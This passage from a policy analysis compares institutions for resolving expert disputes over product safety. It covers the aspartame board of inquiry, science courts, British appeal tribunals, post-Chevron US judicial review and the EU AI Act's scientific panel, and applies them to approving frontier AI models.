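| Investigating and auditing Searle's studies | December 1975 to March 1979 | 39 months |
| Settling the questions, choosing members and preparing | March 1979 to January 1980 | 10 months |
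| Hearing and writing the decision | January to October 1980 | 8 months |
| Commissioner's review | October 1980 to July 1981 | 9 months |

The Board accounted for only a small part of the delay, but the experience gave nobody much reason to ask for another one. The objectors won before the Board but later lost. Searle had to wait, and on the day the Board issued its decision, the company sued to keep the Commissioner from taking too long to issue his own. The FDA needed a second panel to review the Board's work. In the 1980s the agency convened another board for Depo-Provera, an injectable contraceptive, and its members also found the safety evidence inadequate. An ordinary advisory committee gives the FDA outside advice after a meeting of a day or two, and the agency can depart from that advice without a formal reversal.

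### The science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist and engineer, had proposed a more ambitious institution in the journal *Science* in 1967. He thought that government decisions about technology mixed scientific questions with political ones, which let officials present a policy preference as a scientific finding. His institution, later called the science court, would answer only the scientific questions. Scientists would argue each side and cross-examine each other before judges who were also scientists but had no stake in the outcome. The judges would publish their findings and leave the policy decision to elected officials. In 1976 a presidential task force proposed trying the idea as an experiment.

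No permanent court followed. In the late 1970s Minnesota's governor offered a science court to farmers fighting a high-voltage power line, but the two sides could not agree on what it would decide. The farmers cared about the line's health effects, but also about whether the state needed it and had the right to put it on their land.

Critics' main objection was that facts and values cannot be cleanly separated, and the aspartame dispute supports them. Even deciding whether aspartame causes brain tumors in rats requires a value judgment, because no experiment can rule out every possible increase and someone has to decide how small an increase a study must be able to detect. Searle had used 40 rats of each sex per dose group, but it would have needed 320 to have a 90% chance of detecting a 5% increase. Larger groups would have meant more expense and delay, so a judge who called 40 sufficient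 would also have been making a judgment about acceptable risk.

Other critics worried that cross-examination rewards skilled debaters and drives the two sides further apart. A formal verdict might also make the science seem more settled than it is. Kantrowitz's supporters could reply that officials already rely on scientific judgments, usually without showing how anyone reached them.

The main objection does not rule out a modest version of the idea, in which the judges report how likely the studies were to miss an increase of a given size but not whether that was good enough. For aspartame, they could have written that the tests would miss a 5% increase about seven times in ten. Hayes would then have had to explain why that was acceptable. In an AI case, the judges could estimate how often a dangerous model would pass the developer's tests, and someone with political authority could decide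 what rate to tolerate.

### Appeals to a specialist tribunal

A board of inquiry considers the science before the final decision, while British tribunals hear challenges to decisions that regulators have already made. The Competition Appeal Tribunal hears challenges to decisions by the Competition and Markets Authority, the main antitrust regulator, and some other agencies. A senior lawyer or judge normally sits with two other members, who may be economists, accountants or business people. The regulator cannot overturn the tribunal's decision the way Hayes overturned the Board's, but either side may appeal to a higher court on a point of law.

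Parliament has told the tribunal to apply different tests to different decisions. When the authority finds that companies have fixed prices, the tribunal reviews the merits. It considers the evidence on the points a company raises, and it can change the fine or make any other decision the authority could have made. When the authority blocks a merger, the tribunal applies the principles of judicial review, so the most it can do is cancel the decision and send it back to the authority.

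In 2021, for example, the authority ordered Meta to sell Giphy, a library of animated images. The tribunal rejected nearly all of Meta's arguments but found that the authority had unfairly withheld information about a rival's deal. The authority disclosed more, reconsidered the case and ordered the sale again in 2022.

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, appeals against fines and other enforcement notices from Ofcom, the communications regulator, go to the Upper Tribunal. The tribunal, which also hears many unrelated kinds of case, must apply judicial review principles to these appeals.

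The choice between the two tests would have mattered for aspartame. A court on judicial review would have asked whether Hayes considered the Board's objections and gave rational reasons for rejecting them, and he probably would have passed. A tribunal reviewing the merits would have had to decide for itself whether a 3.5% tumor rate in untreated rats was believable, and whether the studies were large enough. (How far American courts now defer to agencies is a matter for the next section.)

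Merits review can correct a substantive mistake that judicial review would leave in place. But it takes longer and gives wealthy companies a reason to fight every decision. Partly for these reasons, Parliament moved most appeals against Ofcom's telecoms decisions from merits review to judicial review in 2017.

For AI safety cases, the best choice between merits review and judicial review depends on the reviewer's objection. Experts can judge at least as well as a regulator whether a test was sound, so merits review makes sense for objections to the evidence. Judicial review suits an objection that the acceptable level of risk is set too high, because a tribunal has no better claim than the regulator to set that level.

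Developers would appeal only refusals, as drug companies do at the FDA, so a tribunal that heard only developers' appeals would never consider a wrongly approved model. British law lets some third parties challenge regulators' decisions. Those with a sufficient interest can challenge competition decisions, and anyone "aggrieved" by a merger decision can apply for review. Under the Online Safety Act, people other than the recipient of a notice can appeal if they have a sufficient interest and the tribunal's permission. A similar rule for AI could let an outside evaluator appeal a model's approval.

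An appeal against a competition fine suspends the fine, but the rest of the decision normally stays in force unless the tribunal orders otherwise. Applied to AI, this rule would keep a refused model off the market during the developer's appeal and an approved model on the market during an objector's appeal. Both happened with aspartame, which the FDA kept off the market until Hayes approved it. In 1983 objectors asked a court to suspend the approvals for dry foods and soft drinks. Aspartame stayed on sale throughout the case, which the objectors lost repeatedly before the Supreme Court declined to hear it in 1986.

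### What an AI tribunal would need

The aspartame Board had three distinguished scientists but no statistician, and some of its weakest reasoning was statistical. An AI tribunal would need someone who designs model evaluations, someone who can judge their statistical strength, and a specialist in the danger at issue, such as hacking or biology. Many of the best candidates work for developers or depend on them for access to models. Letting each side nominate members would help, and Young's vote against Searle suggests that nominees can be independent. After *Slaughter*, though, an American President could probably remove the members.

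The FDA's rules for boards of inquiry put almost all the evidence on the public record, which would be reckless if the evidence included instructions for making a pathogen. An AI tribunal hearing such evidence would need secure premises and members with security clearances. The parties would still need to see the evidence to answer it, as the Giphy case showed. British competition cases often use a confidentiality ring, in which named lawyers and experts may read sensitive documents but not pass them on. An AI tribunal could use one for the developer and the objecting reviewer, then publish its reasons with the dangerous details removed.

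The tribunal should also be able to order new tests. The aspartame Board could only ask for more animal studies, which take years. Many AI evaluations take days or weeks. If a tribunal suspected that the testers had given a model poor tools, it could have someone repeat the test with better tools before it ruled. This would require access to the model as well as the developer's documents.

Speed would be the hardest requirement to meet. The FDA took eight months from announcing the Board to opening its hearing, and the Board took another eight to rule. A standing panel would avoid most of the first delay, and a fixed deadline could shorten the second. The tribunal could also send both sides its draft factual findings and allow a few days for corrections. Given such a draft, Searle or the Bureau would surely have noticed that the two rats had lived for more than a year.

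## What courts review after the end of Chevron deference

A company that loses before an American regulator normally goes to a federal court, which reviews the decision under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law on how federal agencies make decisions. Unlike a British tribunal hearing an appeal against a price-fixing fine, the court can seldom decide the whole case afresh. For 40 years the best-known rule for these reviews was Chevron deference, named after a 1984 air pollution case. A court first asked whether Congress had clearly answered the question in dispute. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading the agency offered, even if the judges preferred another.

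In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a challenge to a fisheries rule, six Supreme Court justices overruled Chevron. Courts must now use their own judgment about what a statute means. An agency's reading can still persuade them, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the law passed and has kept to it, but it cannot bind them. The majority reasoned that many ambiguities are accidents rather than grants of power, and that judges are trained to interpret laws. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan argued that Congress would rather leave some questions to scientists, such as when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under drug law.

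The ruling matters less for safety disputes than its fame suggests, because most reviewers' objections are not about the meaning of a statute.

### Three questions in one phrase

Suppose Congress requires developers to get a federal agency's approval before they deploy a frontier model, and forbids the agency to approve any model that poses an "unacceptable risk". A dispute over those two words can raise three questions, which courts treat differently:

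| Question | Example | What a court does |
|---|---|---|
| What does the statute mean? | Does "risk" include harm by criminals who steal the model? | Decides for itself |
| What does the statute leave to the agency? | Is a yearly one-in-100,000 chance of 1,000 deaths acceptable? | Decides whether Congress left the choice to the agency, then checks that the choice was within the limits and reasoned |
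| Is a technical finding reasonable? | Can the model make a novice as good at hacking as an apprentice? | Checks that the agency considered the evidence and explained its conclusion |

Courts' answers to the middle question are the hardest to predict. The Supreme Court accepted in *Loper Bright* that Congress often gives agencies discretion, which courts should then respect. Congress can do this expressly, as in a nuclear safety law that requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard" and requires the NRC to define that term. It can also give discretion by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable".

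"Unacceptable" looks like one of those flexible words, but a developer could argue otherwise. Mulvey and Pepson (2026), in *A New Age Dawns on First Street*, say that *Loper Bright* left several questions open, including how courts should police such grants of discretion. (Mulvey was on the legal team that won the case.) *Chevron's Legacy* (2025), in the Harvard Law Review's online forum, argues that a statute can give an agency power to interpret it without saying so explicitly. Congress could avoid most of this argument by adding "as the agency determines by rule".

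If Congress left the risk threshold to the agency, a court hearing an objection that it is too lax will probably accept any figure the agency can justify. If Congress did not, the judges must decide what "unacceptable" means, and they might conclude that a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the example Clymer and colleagues gave in 2024, is unacceptable on any sensible reading.

### Deference to technical findings

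Courts' deference to agencies on technical findings never depended on Chevron. The APA requires a court to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". Under this standard, a court asks whether the decision was reasonable and reasonably explained, not whether it was right. In a 1983 case about car safety restraints, the Supreme Court said an agency could fail this test by relying on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignoring an important part of the problem, or giving an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

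That same month, also before Chevron, the Supreme Court decided *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983), a dispute about nuclear waste. The NRC had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried waste would release nothing into the environment, though it admitted that this was uncertain because water might get into the burial site. An appeals court struck down the rule because boards could not take the uncertainty into account when they considered a particular plant. All eight participating justices voted to reverse, because the assumption had a limited purpose, it was one figure in a table that was cautious overall, and the agency was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

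An AI agency's lawyers would certainly quote those words. But nobody in the case seriously challenged the NRC's prediction, only how the agency had handled the uncertainty. The justices also relied on the agency's description of what might go wrong. The case therefore gives less support to an agency whose central technical finding is in dispute, and even less to one that did not disclose its doubts.

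The dispute in *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989) was closer to a reviewer's objection. The Army Corps of Engineers was building a dam in Oregon when documents from state wildlife officials and a federal soil agency suggested that it had underestimated the environmental damage. The Corps's experts disagreed. The appeals court thought the new information was probably accurate and that the Corps had not evaluated it carefully enough. The Supreme Court sided with the Corps. An agency may rely on "the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts" even when a court finds the other side more persuasive, according to *Case Law Details*, a summary by AASHTO, an association of state transportation officials. The court must still look at the agency's reasoning and should not defer automatically.

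*Marsh* protects an agency whose experts disagree with outside experts. It gives less protection to an official who overrules the agency's own experts, who would need other qualified opinions or a good explanation to justify the decision.

A year after *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court returned to the question of what courts should leave to agencies in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The Surface Transportation Board, a railroad regulator, had approved an 88-mile line to carry oil out of a basin in Utah. An appeals court canceled the approval because the board's 3,600-page environmental statement did not fully analyze the extra drilling and refining the line might cause. The justices unanimously reversed. The law requires a "detailed" statement, and the majority said that the meaning of "detailed" is a legal question for courts. But it said that which details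 a given statement needs is mostly a question of fact, which the agency can answer better. The majority also repeated that courts should be at their most deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions.

Commentators found the two rulings hard to reconcile. Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, contrasted the sweeping deference in *Seven County* with the justices' growing hostility towards agencies. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) left open whether the Court had clarified the old standard, changed it or invented a new one. The rulings are consistent in principle, because *Loper Bright* covers legal questions and *Seven County* mostly covers factual ones. But an agency can often choose which kind of question to present, and if it wants deference, it will describe the dispute as one about evidence.

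*Seven County* also has limited application here. The majority relied heavily on the fact that the environmental law in that case requires agencies only to study harm, not to prevent it. Our imagined AI law forbids approval of a dangerous model, so a court would have to ask whether the finding on risk was reasonable, not just whether the agency's report was adequate.

A closer comparison is the law on new tobacco products, under which the FDA must refuse any product unless the applicant shows that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, decided in April 2025, the Supreme Court reviewed the FDA's refusal of flavored e-cigarettes. An appeals court had found that the agency misled applicants about the studies it would require. The justices unanimously disagreed, but sent back the question of whether an error the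 FDA had admitted mattered. So an agency can still refuse a product for insufficient evidence if it has been reasonably consistent about the evidence it wants.

Agencies lose under this standard, often because they failed to answer an objection. In *Ohio v. EPA*, decided the day before *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court suspended a plan to reduce ozone pollution that drifts across state lines. Commenters had asked whether the plan would still make sense if some of the 23 states dropped out. Five justices thought the Environmental Protection Agency had probably not given an adequate answer. The other four thought the plan did not depend on the number of states, and that hardly anyone had raised the point clearly. The majority needed to decide only whether the agency had dealt with the question, not whether the plan was scientifically sound.

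### Who can sue

A developer whose model the agency refuses can easily sue. In *Seven County*, the Supreme Court noted that a refused applicant can ordinarily challenge the decision, for instance by arguing that the agency gave environmental harm too much weight. The developer's business partners may also be able to sue. In June 2025 the justices let retailers challenge the FDA's refusal of a vaping product, because the tobacco law allows suits by anyone "adversely affected". Under a law with similar wording, a company that had planned to build a product on the refused model could probably sue.

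An outsider who thinks the agency should have refused has a much harder time suing, because anyone who sues in federal court needs standing. That means a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion challenged the FDA's decisions to relax the rules on mifepristone, an abortion pill. They did not prescribe it, and the agency did not require them to do anything. They argued that they might have to treat patients who had complications, and that their organizations had spent money opposing the drug. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this did not give them standing. It also rejected the argument that somebody must be able to sue, since some disputes belong with Congress and the voters.

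Risks from AI fit the rules on standing badly. The Colorado county in *Seven County* could point to a railroad and the places its trains would pass through, but a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe from an AI model falls on everyone, wherever they live. Courts tend to see a fear that everyone shares as a political complaint, not a personal injury. The harm may also depend on what unknown criminals decide to do. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that lawyers and journalists who feared that the government would intercept their calls lacked standing, because their fear rested on a chain of guesses about other people's decisions. The Court also held that they could not create standing by spending money on precautions.

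Congress can also limit who may challenge an agency's decision in court. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), Texas and a landowning company challenged a license to store spent nuclear fuel in west Texas. The law governing these suits allows only a "party" to the agency's proceeding to sue. Texas had submitted comments, which did not make it a party, and the NRC had refused to let the company join. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that neither could sue, so it did not decide whether the license was lawful.

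Similar wording in an AI law could shut out nearly everyone but the developer. Safety cases contain trade secrets and dangerous details, so an agency might well review them in private, and outsiders cannot join a proceeding they don't know about.

Dissenting staff can rarely sue, because a reviewer whose advice the agency rejects has suffered no personal injury in the legal sense. If managers punish the reviewer for the advice, the resulting employment dispute usually goes to the Merit Systems Protection Board first. Unger could not have challenged the eteplirsen approval in court. A staff objection usually reaches a judge only if someone else sues and the objection is in the agency's file.

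### While the court decides

Filing a suit does not normally suspend the agency's decision. The person suing has to ask for a stay, an order that puts the decision on hold. A court considers how likely the person is to win, whether they would suffer irreparable harm without the stay, how much a stay would hurt others, and where the public interest lies. The Supreme Court said in *Nken v. Holder* (2009) that a mere possibility of irreparable harm isn't enough.

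This test works poorly for low-probability disasters. If the agency approves a model and the developer publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can recall the copies. The harm would be irreparable, but even the group suing may think the chance of it is one in a thousand. A court that asks only whether the harm is likely will refuse the stay. Congress could tell courts to consider the size of the harm as well as its probability, or it could suspend every contested approval for a few weeks to give a judge time to read the file.

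What a stay does also depends on the default rule. If developers need approval before they deploy, suspending a refusal does not help them much, because they still lack the approval. If they can deploy unless the agency stops them, suspending the agency's order puts the model on the market. A developer would therefore gain far more from an early court ruling under the second system. (Later sections cover review by the European Union's courts and under the proposed FRONTIER Act.)

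### Fines and juries

An agency must also be able to punish a developer that deploys without approval. The Supreme Court made this harder in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The Securities and Exchange Commission had used internal proceedings to fine a hedge fund manager for fraud. The Court held that he had a right to a jury, because fines are a traditional remedy of the law courts and the charge closely resembled ordinary fraud.

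The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) describes a way around the problem, which the Supreme Court upheld by eight votes to one on June 4, 2026. The Federal Communications Commission had ordered four phone companies to pay between $12 million and $80 million each for mishandling customers' location data. The Court allowed this because the orders do not bind anyone. A company can refuse to pay, and the Justice Department must then persuade a jury, which owes no deference to the agency's findings. No interest builds up on the unpaid fine, and the agency cannot hold it against the company. Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* (2026) points out that the justices relied partly on an explicit statutory right to a jury, so Congress should write one into any AI law that copies this system.

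*Jarkesy* would probably not affect a refusal of approval, because a refusal is not a fine. But the wording of the offense would affect what a jury has to decide. If the law punishes anyone who deploys a model that poses an unacceptable risk, a jury might have to judge the hacking tests from scratch. If it punishes anyone who deploys without approval, the jury would mainly have to decide whether the developer did so, and the technical dispute would stay in the review of the refusal, where the agency gets deference.

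An AI agency could also argue that it can impose fines without a jury under the "public rights" exception, which the Supreme Court has applied to safety standards that don't resemble traditional lawsuits. But in *Jarkesy* the Court warned against stretching the exception, so Congress would be unwise to rely on it if it wanted the fines to hold up in court.

Jury trials also give the Justice Department more influence. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department could decline to bring a case even when the agency had found a violation. Congress could instead let the agency's own lawyers take cases to court.

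### A developer sues over a refusal

Suppose a developer applies for approval under the imagined law and shows that its model failed every hacking test. A reviewer objects that the testers gave the model poor tools, and estimates that a dangerous model would have failed the same tests 60% of the time. The agency agrees and refuses approval. The law allows suits by anyone adversely affected, so the developer goes to court.

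A developer's best argument against a refusal is likely to be about what the statute means. It might argue that "risk" covers only the danger the model adds to what criminals can already do with other tools, and that the agency wrongly counted the total danger. Since *Loper Bright*, the court has to decide for itself what "risk" means. If it agrees with the developer, the refusal fails, however sound the reviewer's objection was.

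The developer could also argue that the agency changed its standards, for example if it approved a rival's model a month earlier based on the same tests. An agency may change its mind, but it has to acknowledge the change and give reasons. If it cannot identify a relevant difference between the two models, a court may well overturn the refusal.

The developer's weakest argument is that the reviewer was wrong. The developer would have to show that no reasonable agency could have agreed with the reviewer, and if the law puts the burden of proof on the applicant, the agency only needs to have found that the tests left too much doubt. Another reviewer's memo in favor of approval would help a little by showing that the objection was open to dispute, but under *Marsh*, an agency may choose between reasonable experts.

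The developer has a much better chance in court if it repeated the tests with better tools and submitted the results before the decision, but the agency didn't respond to them. Ignoring those results would be much like the failure the Supreme Court saw in *Ohio v. EPA*. Courts normally don't consider results submitted after the decision, because they review the record the agency had when it decided. So even a developer that expects to sue should answer an objection fully while the agency is still considering it.

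Winning in court would not by itself allow the developer to release the model. The court would normally send the case back to the agency, which could refuse again with a better explanation, as the British merger authority did when it ordered the sale of Giphy a second time. By then the developer may have a newer model and little interest in releasing the old one.

### An outside group sues over an approval

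In the other case, the agency's staff make the same objection and recommend refusal, but the agency's head approves the model. The staff file a written dissent, and an AI safety advocacy group wants to sue.

A campaign group that wants to challenge the agency's decision first needs a plaintiff with standing. Neither the group's concern about AI nor the money it spends on campaigning counts as an injury. A better candidate would be a hospital that criminals have already attacked with an earlier version of the model, if it can show that the new version makes another attack imminent. Even then, the court may decide that it would have to guess what criminals will do. A rival developer that lost customers because the agency held it to a stricter standard would have a more ordinary kind of injury, although it may care more about its market share than about the reviewer's dissent. If the law allows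 only parties to the agency's proceeding to sue, the plaintiff must also have joined that proceeding.

If it gets past this stage, the group must show that the approval was unreasonable or unlawful. It doesn't have to prove that the dissenters were right, and proving it might not be enough. The dissent helps mainly because the agency cannot claim that nobody raised the problem. The judge can check whether the agency responded to the 60% estimate when it approved the system. If it didn't, it probably ignored an important part of the problem. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled against new rules for grazing on public land partly because the Bureau of Land Management had brushed aside its own experts' concerns.

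If the agency's head did answer, as Hayes did over aspartame, the group will probably lose. Even Woodcock's explanation of the eteplirsen approval might have survived, because she gave a scientific argument for rejecting the 10% cut-off. Her remark about Sarepta's need for capital would have been a greater legal risk, because a company's finances have nothing to do with whether a drug works, and an agency may not base a decision on a factor Congress did not want it to consider. A dissenter who knows of such a reason should record it, because the published decision may leave it out.

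The group might also have a legal argument. If the agency's head accepted the staff's estimate of the danger but thought the model's economic benefits outweighed it, the court would have to decide whether a ban on "unacceptable risk" allows the agency to weigh benefits against risk. Under Chevron, the agency would have won with any permissible reading of the ban, so here the end of deference helps people who want stricter regulation.

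The wording of a dissent also matters. The agency's head can probably reject an opinion about the threshold, such as "This model is too dangerous," but needs to answer an objection such as "These tests would miss a dangerous model 60% of the time, and the draft approval does not mention it." A concession in a dissent can help the agency in court. In *Baltimore Gas*, two of the NRC's commissioners had written separately that they were unhappy with the assumption about buried waste. One of them, Victor Gilinsky, criticized the whole table but found it "virtually inconceivable" that its figures would affect whether a plant got a license. The Supreme Court called the separate views significant and counted them in the agency's favor.

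Judges can consider a reviewer's dissent only if they see it. Agencies often leave internal memos out of the record they send to court, arguing that officials need to debate candidly, and courts often accept this. Someone who challenges a drug approval can at least cite the disagreements that the FDA publishes. An AI law could require the agency to put every unresolved staff objection in the record, with secret details under seal.

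Even a group that wins in court may not get the model withdrawn. The Supreme Court wrote in *Seven County* that a flawed environmental statement need not lead a court to cancel an approval, at least if there is no reason to think the agency might have refused after a better study. Marotta, in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, reads this as a possible endorsement of a remedy that lower courts already use, in which the agency must redo its analysis while the project goes ahead. The staff's recommendation to refuse would be some evidence that the outcome could have been different. But the agency's head has already read and rejected it, and by the time the court rules, thousands of businesses may depend on the model. The judge may well leave it on the market and ask the agency for a better explanation.

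## The EU AI Act: the scientific panel's alerts and the Commission's decision

Unlike the imagined American law, the European Union's AI Act lets a developer release a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, without a regulator's approval. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can then investigate the model, restrict it or take it off the market, mostly through its AI Office. A panel of outside scientists can send the AI Office a formal warning about a model, known as a qualified alert. The Commission has to consider an alert but doesn't have to act on it, and the developer can keep offering the model in the meantime.

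### Who sits on the panel

Article 68 of the Act created the panel, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains its detailed rules. The Commission appoints up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms after a public call. Each EU country, as well as Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have one to three nationals on the panel if suitable people apply. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries.

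The Commission opened applications for the scientific panel in June 2025 and appointed 60 members on June 1, 2026, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The appointments came two months before the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began. Most of the members work in universities, and they nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair, according to the Commission's page about the panel.

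During their terms, members cannot work for an AI provider (the Act's word for a developer) or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest, their own or their close family's, that might reasonably seem to compromise them, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. The regulation sets no waiting period for people who have recently left a developer or who want to join one after their terms.

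The Commission can dismiss panel members who break the rules on independence or confidentiality, but the regulation doesn't let it dismiss them for their opinions. Formally, this gives them more protection than most American commissioners have after *Slaughter*. But their terms last only two years, and the Commission decides whether to renew them.

### How the panel issues an alert

Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the scientific panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the Act's category of models with "systemic risk". Developers of models in this category have extra duties to assess and reduce dangers. The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, a measure of computation.

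Panel members can start work on an alert on their own initiative. The alert must identify a contact at the developer and set out the facts and the reasons for concern. A majority of the panel, currently 31 of 60 members, must approve it before the panel sends it to the AI Office through a secure system.

Some unresolved objections would not justify an alert. A reviewer who says that a developer's tests would miss a dangerous model 60% of the time has shown that the safety case is weak, but not that the model is dangerous. Buhl and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer, but for an alert the burden is on the panel, which needs a reason to suspect a particular risk. Suspicion is a fairly low standard, so a reviewer might meet it by adding evidence that criminals are already trying to use similar models against European hospitals.

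The developer holds most of the relevant evidence. The panel can ask the Commission to demand documents, but a rapporteur, the member in charge of a particular task, must make the request with the backing of at least a third of the panel. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and must explain a refusal. If members start an alert themselves and the Commission has not appointed a rapporteur, it is unclear whether anyone on the panel can make the request.

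Even when the Commission agrees, only the rapporteur and up to two contributors may read the documents, so at least 28 of the 31 votes needed for an alert would have to come from members who have not seen them. This restriction protects trade secrets, but some scientists may reasonably refuse to back a serious accusation based only on what at most three colleagues tell them.

### What the Commission must do with it

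The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use the Commission's powers. If it decides not to, it closes the alert. It can also ask the panel for more information, and the alert does not count as complete until the panel supplies it.

The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for documents or a national authority's request for help, but it does not require reasons for closing an alert. The Commission must consider the warning and make a decision, but under the regulation it can reject the panel's view without replying. The Commission's duty is weaker than the Secretary of Energy's duty to answer the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in public.

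If the Commission does act, it can use these powers:

| Power | When the Commission can use it | What it must do first |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information (Article 91) | To check whether the developer is complying, or when the panel makes a justified request | State the legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert | Consult the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states |
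| Ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | When "necessary and appropriate"; for reducing a risk, after an evaluation has raised serious concern | Normally, hear the developer |
| Impose a fine (Article 101) | When a developer has broken the rules or defied one of the requests above, intentionally or negligently | Send its preliminary findings and hear the developer |

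To evaluate a model, the Commission can hire independent experts, including panel members, and demand access to the model and even its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. Although Article 93 uses the word "request", the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects orders to fix problems to outnumber large fines in the first year. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), he argues that an order to stop using a system until someone proves that it complies could hurt more than a fine.

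The Commission could use any of these powers, such as sending questions or running an evaluation, without an alert from the panel. An alert gives the AI Office a good reason to investigate and requires it to decide by a deadline whether to start. The AI Office can meet this requirement by sending the developer a list of questions, and the Act sets no date for finishing the investigation.

The AI Office can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it asks for information or demands changes. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and declare the matter closed, which could settle an objection quickly. When the Commission takes up an alert, the panel's secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on the measures, so the objectors may have some influence on the terms. But the Commission decides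 whether the offer is good enough, and the panel cannot keep the case open.

### The developer's rights

Before taking a measure, the Commission must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond. Article 94 applies this rule from EU product safety law. In an emergency, the Commission can act first and hear the developer afterwards.

The developer can then ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, normally within two months, and can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. A lawsuit does not suspend the decision unless the court orders it, so a restricted model normally stays restricted during the case. The model stays available, however, while the Commission is still considering an objection. The developer therefore has a strong incentive to prolong the Commission's review but very little to gain from prolonging the lawsuit.

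EU judges review the Commission's technical findings much as American judges review an agency's, without deciding the questions afresh. They have more freedom with fines, which they can cancel, reduce or increase.

### Pfizer Animal Health and the duty to answer scientists

EU judges have also had to decide what an institution owes scientists whose advice it rejects. The leading case concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Denmark banned it in 1998, fearing that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people, making related medicines less useful.

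The Commission asked its scientific committee on animal nutrition, which found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. The Council of ministers banned the additive across the EU that December anyway. Pfizer, the only company that made it, sued.

In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) held that the committee's opinion did not bind the EU institutions. But an institution that rejects such an opinion must give reasons of a scientific level "at least commensurate with that of the opinion". It can get another opinion from the same committee or rely on other evidence of similar weight. It can also use the parts of the committee's analysis that it accepts.

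The Council passed this test. It had relied on some of the committee's own findings and on reports by other expert bodies, and the court accepted that it could act before anyone had proved the danger, as long as it was not purely hypothetical. Pfizer lost its case almost four years after the ban, which a judge had refused to suspend in the meantime.

The *Pfizer* test is stricter than the one Robert Califf applied at the FDA, where he deferred to Woodcock unless the data "could not" support her conclusion. Under *Pfizer*, an official could not reject Unger's 10% cut-off for dystrophin by citing 30 years of experience, but Woodcock's criticism of the published studies might have been enough. Hayes's point-by-point reply on aspartame is close to what the court had in mind.

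The rule is harder to apply to a qualified alert. The Council had been more cautious than its scientists, and a company with a lot of money at stake took it to court. If the Commission ignored an alert, the panel would want action and the Commission would not, so the developer would have no reason to sue. The panel could not sue either, because it is not a legal person. EU law lets private parties challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if it concerns them directly and individually, which an AI safety group could hardly show.

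An EU government could try to challenge the Commission in court for closing an alert, because it does not have to show a personal interest. It would first have to persuade the court that closing an alert is a decision with legal effects, even though the Act says only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The Commission could also argue that the *Pfizer* rule does not apply because an alert expresses a suspicion, not a full scientific opinion.

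The rule is therefore most likely to matter when the Commission restricts a model after the panel has advised that it is safe. The developer would then sue, as Pfizer did, and the Commission would need scientific reasons as good as the panel's. If the Commission does nothing about a model that the panel thinks is dangerous, it will probably never have to justify that in court.

### When outside evaluators disagree with a developer

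Most objections will arise while outside evaluators are testing a model for its developer, long before the panel hears of them. NPR reported that the Act recommends outside evaluation but does not require it. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described it as an obligation for very capable models. The Act itself requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, but does not specify who must do so. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, contains a firmer commitment to outside evaluation.

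Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused. Developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while the rest must show this another way. The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, unless the model is at least as safe as one the signatory has already assessed, or the signatory searched early and found no suitable evaluator.

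The Code has no procedure for settling a disagreement between an outside evaluator and the developer. The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it has set in advance, and must not release the model if the risk is unacceptable. It must then send the AI Office a report on the model that includes any available reports from the outside evaluators and describes whether and how their input affected the decision to go ahead.

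This is a mild form of comply or explain, in which the explanation goes to the regulator and the public may get only a summary. The Code does not clearly require a point-by-point answer to an evaluator's objection, so a developer could write that it had considered the objection and found it unpersuasive. The report is due only when the model goes on the market, so the AI Office may first learn of the objection on the day of release.

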